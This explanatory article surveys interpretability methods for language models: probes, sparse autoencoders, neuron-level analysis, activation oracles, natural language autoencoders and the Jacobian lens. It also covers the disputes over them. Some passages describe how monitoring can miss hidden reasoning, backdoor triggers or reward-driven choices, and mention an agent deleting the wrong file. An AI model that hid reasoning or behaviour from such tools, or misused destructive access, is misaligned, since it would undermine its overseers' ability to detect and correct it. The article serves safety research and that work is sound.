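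Larger networks have room for more directions. Kimi K3 uses lists of 7,168 numbers, and two random directions in a list that long typically overlap by about 0.01 instead of 0.5, so a network could fit many more directions than it has numbers with little loss. But the errors add up, and with 100 other concepts active at full strength, a typical reading would be off by about 0.12.

If superposition is the right explanation, the right unit of analysis is the direction rather than the neuron. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two neurons represent two concepts with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts never interfere, yet the first neuron fires for both. A network might also represent a concept in some non-linear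 way, or build its representations out of parts that do not correspond to separate features.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The cheapest way to find a direction is a *linear probe*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* imagines an AI with three neurons. A researcher gives it texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), and the line from zero to that point is the cat direction. In practice researchers usually collect examples with and without the concept and fit a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that

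*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. Here *a* is the activation and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Researchers need examples of deception to train a probe for it, and they cannot train one for a motive that has not occurred to them. The probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the concept, as a bird classifier may learn to detect foliage instead of birds. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, and the model may not use it.

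A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to find the concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as an encoder followed by a decoder. A common version is

*z* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Dz* + *c*

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list *z* is much longer than *a*, and each of its numbers states how strongly one feature is present. Each column of *D* is the direction that belongs to that feature, and *â* is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

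‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ |*zⱼ*|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in *z* to zero. The parameter λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers or a language model then read the texts on which each feature is most active and write a label for it.

No term in this formula refers to meaning, and the triangle shows the problem this can cause. A dictionary with three arrows of length 1 represents "cat and car" as one unit of cat plus one unit of car, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for a fourth arrow, one pointing halfway between those two can rebuild the same activation just as exactly, at a penalty of only λ. Training will favour this extra entry even though the network has only three concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly warns against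 thinking that an SAE reveals a network's one true set of features.

### What the dictionaries found and what they missed

The method did produce striking results in models that people were using. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Anthropic identified millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially increased that feature's activation, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant, until they reversed the change. This showed that the feature could cause the model to mention the bridge, rather than just being active when the topic came up. The researchers also found individual neurons harder to interpret than features, according to Zvi's *i am the golden gate bridge*.

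A year later Anthropic traced how features act on one another. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes a test in which Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, and they could not have discovered otherwise from the output alone.

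SAEs did less well in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and tested them on new ones. Ordinary linear probes were close to perfect and did better than the detectors that used SAEs. The team had good reason to expect the opposite, because a detector that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training examples. They then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

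Their post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, also reports that many features that seemed to have a clear meaning failed to fire when they should have. One cause is *feature absorption*. An "animal" feature may stay at zero for cats because a "cat" feature already covers them, and using one feature instead of two reduces the penalty. Anyone relying on the "animal" feature would have no warning that it missed cats.

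In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) across 113 classification tasks and in harder conditions. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results misled them several times, and that each improvement vanished once they compared it with a strong enough method. Their negative result is more credible because they had wanted SAEs to succeed.

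These comparisons concern tasks where researchers already know what to look for, which favors probes. An SAE might still be better for finding the unexpected, but only if its features reflect the model rather than the particular run that trained the SAE.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained dictionaries more than once on the same model, changing the random starting point. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 (roughly 30%) had a close match in another run. In a dictionary of about a million, 22,000 (roughly 2%) did. A label on one of the other 98% may describe a real pattern, but a second team would probably not find the same feature.

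In an even simpler check, researchers trained SAEs on language models whose weights were still random, so the models had learned nothing. The SAEs still produced features that scored well on the usual measures of interpretability. One possible reason is that text itself is full of rare, overlapping patterns, and a random network preserves many of them. The result resembles the saliency maps that still outlined a bird after researchers had scrambled the classifier. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a high interpretability score is not enough to identify them.

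The evidence fits a badly chosen tool just as well as it fits a tangled network. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, argues in *the world inside neural networks* that models often do not represent the world in straight directions. Its example is a model of a car that moves about in a valley. When the researchers shifted the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. The positions formed an orderly pattern, but not a straight line. A tool that detects only straight directions would have to break such a pattern into pieces.

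### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata published his 26,000-word essay under this title on 15 October 2026. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. He now argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network's neurons are mostly understandable as they are.

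Cammarata begins with the neuron, labelled 4e:55. He had seen a grid of its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common, and decided that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape underlying both. He counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object.

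The essay's general explanation is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to detect related ones, and can then extend to patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", then added "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary. In another model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired for "pr", for some Bengali and for web addresses in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found a random mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

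Superposition predicts that a network will put *unrelated* things together, because they rarely occur at the same time and so rarely collide, while recursive generalization predicts that it will put *related* things together, because the same response is useful for both. Cammarata lists superposition as one of five possible reasons why a network can look muddled. The others are poor tools, poor explanations, networks that learned badly, and offshoots. He also suggests that people look too hard for nouns. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares neurons to control flow, the part of a computer program that decides which instructions run next. On this view, what matters about a neuron is what it lets through and what it blocks.

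Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. Some of the functions are surprisingly narrow. One example, quoted by thezvi, is a neuron that tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata reports similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

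He thinks size helps interpretability, because bigger models have more specialised neurons and because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. He therefore doubts that researchers should look for "deception" directly. They may do better to map the whole network and then see which smaller parts contribute to deceptive behaviour. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative.

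Clever reinterpretation is risky because a person with enough imagination can find a common thread in almost anything. Hyperdimensional invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Predicting new cases can show whether this link is insight or coincidence. If the link is real, the neuron should fire for other Italian exports but not for German sports cars. The V-shape reading has survived some tests of this sort, since it covers pool tables as well as cats and accounts for the effect of round shapes. A reading fitted only to examples already seen deserves much less trust.

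### Why 1.7% and 70% do not compare

As thezvi points out, the essay's 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, although enthusiastic accounts of the essay set the two figures side by side. The 1.7% comes from GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model than Qwen3-32B.

Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If the judgements are sound, 500 neurons are enough to place the true share within about four percentage points. But Cammarata's question is different from the one OpenAI asked in 2023.

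In the earlier project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a neuron counted only if the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity. About 5,200 passed. Having one main meaning is an easier standard. Suppose that in every 1,000 tokens, a neuron fires at strength 10 for one token, always the same word, and at strength 2 for 100 others that have nothing in common. A reviewer could fairly say that the word is the neuron's one main meaning. But a label naming the word would account for only about 21% of the variation in the neuron's activity, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test.

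The Qwen3 figure also differs in that it counts poles instead of neurons. In the gated design that most current models use, a neuron's output is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each of these ends is a pole. A neuron whose positive end means one thing and whose negative end means another counts as two clean poles, though an older survey might have called it one polysemantic neuron. Treating the ends separately is technically sound, since they respond to different inputs and have opposite effects, but it makes the percentage higher than a count of single-meaning neurons would be.

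The second look at GPT-2 XL shows that at least some of the opacity researchers reported in 2023 came from the limits of their methods rather than from the network. Nobody has retrained the model since then, so any real part of the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and better questions.

### The dispute

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

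Other criticisms appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

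Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata is counting neuron poles for which somebody can state a main function, while Hilton is estimating how much of a network's workings people understand. People could state a main function for nearly every pole and still understand very little about how the network produces its output. Potts's criticism is stronger against the essay as it first appeared, when its audits were still preliminary, than against the idea that neurons are good units to study, which other teams had already begun to support with experiments.

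The technical companion paper promised in the essay is probably "Neurons as an interpretable basis", by Curt Tigges, Matthew Kowal, Thomas McGrath, Owen Lewis and Cammarata. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites it as a Goodfire publication from November 2026.

Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took this further, with results that partly support both sides. They examined 13 transcoders, which are second networks trained on a model, for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Many of the learned features were copies of single neurons, and in the late layers of most of the models, these copies accounted for about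 half or more of all feature activity. About nine in ten of the copies reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoders, compared with between 1% and 9% of the other features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also support Nanda's objection to the loose definition. They measured how easily a grader could tell the texts that activate one unit from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features at their strongest activations but noticeably worse over their full range, so a label that fits a neuron's strongest responses can fail for its weaker ones. The weaker responses did fall into several coherent groups, which is closer to Cammarata's offshoots than to noise, although they treat these groups as polysemanticity.

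Neurons were also poor at detecting very specific things. The researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. The share for neurons rose to 20.1% in a larger Gemma model, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLPs among many experts. That fits the claim that bigger models have narrower neurons, but most phrases still had no neuron specific to them. Copies of neurons were also much rarer in early layers, possibly because the neurons there are more polysemantic. Cammarata's picture therefore looks strongest for the late layers of large models and weakest near the input, where some form of overlap may well exist.

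### From labelled parts to a predictable whole

Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still need to work out how the neurons combine their inputs. The AND and OR agents from the file-deletion example could both have one neuron for the user's request and another for the owner's agreement, each outputting 0 or 1. A third neuron would add these outputs, subtract a fixed number and fire if the result is positive. Subtracting 1.5 gives the AND agent, and subtracting 0.5 gives the OR agent. The first two neurons have the same labels in both agents, but the number subtracted in the third makes one agent safe and the other dangerous.

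Anyone can look up the number in this example, which is an advantage of studying neurons. The network itself uses neurons and the weights between them, whereas SAE features and their connections are approximations. Researchers have begun to follow connections between neurons in larger models. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced neurons for apology and distress in Gemma 3 27B, using a condensed version of a conversation in which a user sets impossible arithmetic puzzles and keeps rejecting the answers.

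The difficulty is the number of connections. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks covers only one pair. Small errors in labels can also accumulate. If an outcome depends on 100 neurons, and each label independently predicts its neuron correctly 95% of the time, all 100 predictions will be right in about 0.6% of cases.

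Real networks seem easier to simplify than that calculation suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a simple correction for what was missing. The reduced model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than those of a model built from transcoders. Much of the weak, muddled activity therefore seems to matter little on average. But safety researchers also care about rare cases, such as an agent that behaves well in a million conversations and deletes the wrong file in one, and an average over ordinary text provides very little evidence about those.

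Sharkey and colleagues accept two tests of understanding, prediction and practical use, and labelled neurons have so far done better on practical use. Investigators can use the labels to decide where to look, then run an experiment there to check whether a label holds. Nobody has yet predicted from a frontier model's neurons what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, and a safety team that needs an answer this year cannot wait for that. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to piece together an activation's meaning from its parts, and instead train a second language model to describe the whole activation in words.

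## Turning a model's internal states into words

A language model that describes activations is also a black box, and its descriptions will be fluent whether or not they are right. Captions and written reasoning have the same problem. To address it, some researchers since late 2025 have trained the describing model on questions whose answers they know, while others have tested whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description. The most recent method calculates which words an activation makes the original model more likely to say, so it needs no describing model.

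### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation to the placeholder's own list of numbers. If *h* is that list and *v* is the activation,

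*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The added part is therefore always as long as the list it joins, and the remaining layers process the result like any other token.

The oracle learns from about a million examples whose answers the researchers can look up. In some, the other model is told to act in a certain manner, and the oracle answers a question about its tone. In others, the oracle has to say whether a statement is true, or which words came just before or after the activation. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took only about ten hours on one high-end processor.

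In the hardest test, the oracle had to name the secret word in a guessing game. Other researchers had made 20 versions of a small Google model that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle had trained only on the original model, so it could not have learned the secret words in training. It named the right word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that looks inside the model managed just 4%. That is good evidence that the information came from the activations.

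For most questions, an oracle has an easier way to score well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. Asked whether a model believes that a customer is lying, an oracle might recover that the conversation concerns a doubtful refund and judge from that whether the customer is lying. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle may say that a model takes its user for a Russian speaker because the question mentioned that possibility. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found that simple rewordings of a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%. They propose a method that uses no questions and needs no known answers.

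### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) method in May 2026. An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a description, and the *reconstructor* turns the description back into an activation. The researchers have the original activation, so they can measure how close the rebuilt one comes without knowing what either activation means.

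The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a concept, with the activation inserted in place of one token's list of numbers. It writes a description in four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which in the Claude versions is about two-thirds of the way through the model. It processes the description, then multiplies the resulting list of numbers by a learned matrix and adds a learned list to estimate the activation.

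An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been trained to read an activation in place of a word, so both models get a *warm start*. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5, which saw the text but not the activations, to summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. The reconstructor then learned to produce the activations from these summaries. The verbalizer learned to write the summaries from the matching activations, so it starts out writing what Claude would expect a model to think.

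Joint training comes next. If *h* is an activation, *z* the verbalizer's description of it and AR(*z*) the reconstructor's estimate, the loss is the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

over many activations and descriptions, with every activation scaled to length 1. At each step the verbalizer describes a batch of activations. The training program adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its estimates closer, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's more successful descriptions more likely. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. Nothing in the loss requires a description to be true, or even readable.

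The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA reduces this to 0.15, its FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The missing 0.3 may be grammar, layout and exact wording, which short descriptions would leave out, or it may come from the reconstructor's mistakes. It may also contain something important, because squared error measures how large a part of an activation is, not how much it matters. If a plan to delete a file accounts for 1% of the variance, an NLA whose descriptions omit the plan can still reach an FVE of 0.99.

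Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. A warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. After that, the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more steps than the last. An NLA also uses about 500 tokens of text per activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take some five million tokens and cover only one layer, so investigators have to choose which activations to explain.

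### What a successful reconstruction proves

If a model only ever processed two texts, one about a bakery and one about a hospital, the verbalizer could write "tax law" for the bakery and "volcanoes" for the hospital. The reconstructor, trained alongside it, could learn which activation goes with which phrase. The loss would then be zero and the FVE would be 1, even though both descriptions were false.

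This is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, and a description can do that even if nothing it says about the activation is correct. Early results from a similar method, which Slava Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic, also suggest this problem. Chalnev found that descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the model that wrote the descriptions, so some of what the activations contained was lost or distorted in the descriptions.

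Anthropic's team tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, then checking how well the reconstructor worked on the altered text. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the choice or order of words, but it cannot rule out the bakery code, because "tax law" means the same thing in French. A reconstructor that had not trained with this verbalizer would be more likely to expose such a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) scores explanations with an independent reconstructor as well as the original one.

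Anthropic also tested whether editing an explanation could change what the model does, again using the "grab it" couplet. Opus 4.6 usually ends the couplet with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanations at the line break already mention a rabbit. The researchers edited one of these explanations, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two rebuilt activations and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. The model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

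So the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a change that makes the model write about mice. This doesn't show that the original explanation correctly described a plan, since a push towards "mouse" might produce mice in any poem. A second edit avoids this weakness. In a toy game, a user asks for an odd number, but the model has been told that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, although the edit added no word for "odd". Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the choice, but not that it must be a belief about rewards, because the edit would have the same effect on a stored copy of the instructions. The game is also fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

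### How often the explanations are wrong

Explanations from NLAs often contain *confabulations*, specific statements that are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 correctly identified the subject as the Joseon dynasty but described the text as citing a particular chronicle that it never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about finer details.

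Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true when it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for themes and repetition and giving little weight to any single statement. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. This evidence concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Extending the pattern to claims about a model's plans or suspicions is an assumption.

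The training code is public, so other teams have repeated the work on open models. Zhang and Turner trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and varied the warm start. In one version, they added to each of Claude's summaries a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Joint training removed the sentence from all explanations within 100 rounds, presumably because it took up space without improving the reconstruction.

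False statements that did help survived. In another version Claude had instructions to make every statement in its summaries false.

| Warm start | FVE at the end | Claims judged plausible after the warm start | Claims judged plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, though its explanations contained only about a tenth as many plausible claims. A reader could not have told the two apart from FVE alone. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose summaries covered only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the score may depend on a few true words, with the rest of the explanation contributing little.

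These were small NLAs for a small and rather old model, and their claims were much less accurate than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA. But the Opus NLA has the lower FVE, 0.61, so this comparison doesn't support using FVE as a measure of accuracy either.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and trained others on Qwen, Gemma and the Swiss model Apertus. Between 76% and 93% of the claims from the released NLAs contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Given a sentence that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced three different names, all wrong. False claims and badly written sentences increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims in its own models stayed flat.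 The percentages probably overstate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model plans to write next would also have no support in the text so far.

The same explanations were still useful. Another language model, given an explanation but not the source text, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A reader, or a reconstructor, can evidently learn a good deal about a passage from a name that is incorrect but of the right kind.

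Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This is true and rules out half the possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it. The reconstructor has to give a single estimate, and left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so its expected error is the same as without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, "horizontal" shows that the original pointed right, so the verbalizer is rewarded. With this change, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the explanations remained about as informative.

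### Whether the explanations help to predict behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues say that understanding a network includes being able to predict what it will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied a test of this kind to oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders. They collected thousands of odd responses from open models and ran experiments to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that used the names "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

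They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. Other predictor models gave the same result, and an overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings did not help. The tools improved some predictions but misled Opus on others. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared in an NLA's text in only 0.6% of cases.

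Several of these researchers helped build oracles and NLAs, so they had reason to hope for a better result. But their test sets a high bar, because a capable model can already infer a lot from the conversation. It also covers ordinary quirks, not deliberate concealment. Agents with such tools have done better at finding flaws that researchers planted in a model. Descriptions of what an activation contains seem more useful for noticing something hidden than for working out why a model made a particular mistake.

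### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the *Jacobian lens*. This method lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. It has no verbalizer that could confabulate.

Suppose someone changes one number in an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers in the last layer, both for the current token and for later ones. A table of these effects, with an entry for every pair of an earlier and a final number, is called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers computed it at many positions in a thousand texts and took the average:

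*J*ₗ = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) ], with *t′* ≥ *t*

where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation at layer *l* for token *t*, and E stands for the average over texts and positions. To read an activation *h* from layer *l*, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(*h*) = softmax( *W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*) )

Here norm rescales the list, *W* is the model's own matrix that turns a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the readout.

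Averaging separates a concept from its use in any one text. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", an activation that represents a spider pushes the model towards "8". Averaging across a thousand unrelated texts removes that effect and leaves a push towards the word "spider". An older technique, the logit lens, skips the matrix and applies the last step directly. It works fairly well in late layers and badly in earlier ones, where the model arranges its information differently.

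The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, and typically about 25 of these directions are active at once. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in activations at any layer. The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. The measurements do not depend on this comparison, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

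### Tests of report and silent reasoning

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. After they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, the model answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether the J-space has a special role in such reports. They recorded a typical activation for each of many concepts and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part held a median of only 6–7% of the concept's variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 5%, though the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size. An NLA could therefore score well on reconstruction but miss the part that governs what the model reports.

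The lens measures what pushes a model towards saying a word, so some link between the lens and the model's reports is built in. The same directions may not take part in reasoning that the model never writes down, so tests of silent reasoning are more informative. In the prompt about webs, "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

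The lens can also show the steps of a calculation. Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any working, and 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the readout in that order as the activation passed through the layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 as instructed. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". Monitoring written text cannot detect this kind of reasoning, and models such as GPT-6 Astra now do a good deal of it.

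Removing the J-space's most active directions hurt some tasks more than others. Performance on questions with an unstated step fell to near zero at the strongest setting, while the model could still classify texts and answer multiple-choice questions. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once. This fits the idea that written reasoning replaces some of the reasoning a model would otherwise do in its activations.

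### What the lens leaves out

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, yet the swap changed only the answer to the question. A word's appearance in the readout therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the current task.

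The lens can also miss information that the model is using. A model continuing a text with a fixed line width broke its lines in about the right places, which requires some record of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the model was asked how long the line was. The paper warns that if training reinforced a harmful behaviour often enough, it could become automatic in the same way, and the lens might not show it.

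The readout is also a crude form of language. Each entry is a single token, so "prompt injection" (an attack hidden in text that a model processes) appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to longer phrases, and checks them by swapping the activation to see whether the ranking of candidate phrases changes. Longer phrases would still not show how the concepts relate. If the lens lists "owner", "refuse" and "delete" for an agent handling files, the agent may be about to respect the owner's refusal or to ignore it. Some readouts make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

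### Whether a black box can explain a black box

| Method | What it produces | What it is fitted to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An answer to a set question | Questions with known answers | Guessing from the question or the surrounding text |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short passages | Rebuilding the activation | False details that still help the reconstructor |
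| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | Average effects on later outputs | Missing relations, and missing anything not tied to a word |

All of these methods are limited to what can be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to name the trigger, even though methods that examine the network's parts can detect it. A verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it may be unable to name the trigger either.

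The opposite danger is that an interpretation adds something that was not in the activation. Suppose an activation records only that a text mentions bleach and ammonia. A verbalizer is a complete language model with its own knowledge of chemistry, so it may write that the original model is worried about toxic fumes. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the worry was in the activation. Probes and sparse autoencoders have less capacity to introduce such errors, because they do little more than multiply and add. The Jacobian lens uses no second model, but a person who sees "bleach", "gas" and "danger" in its readout can still jump to the same conclusion.

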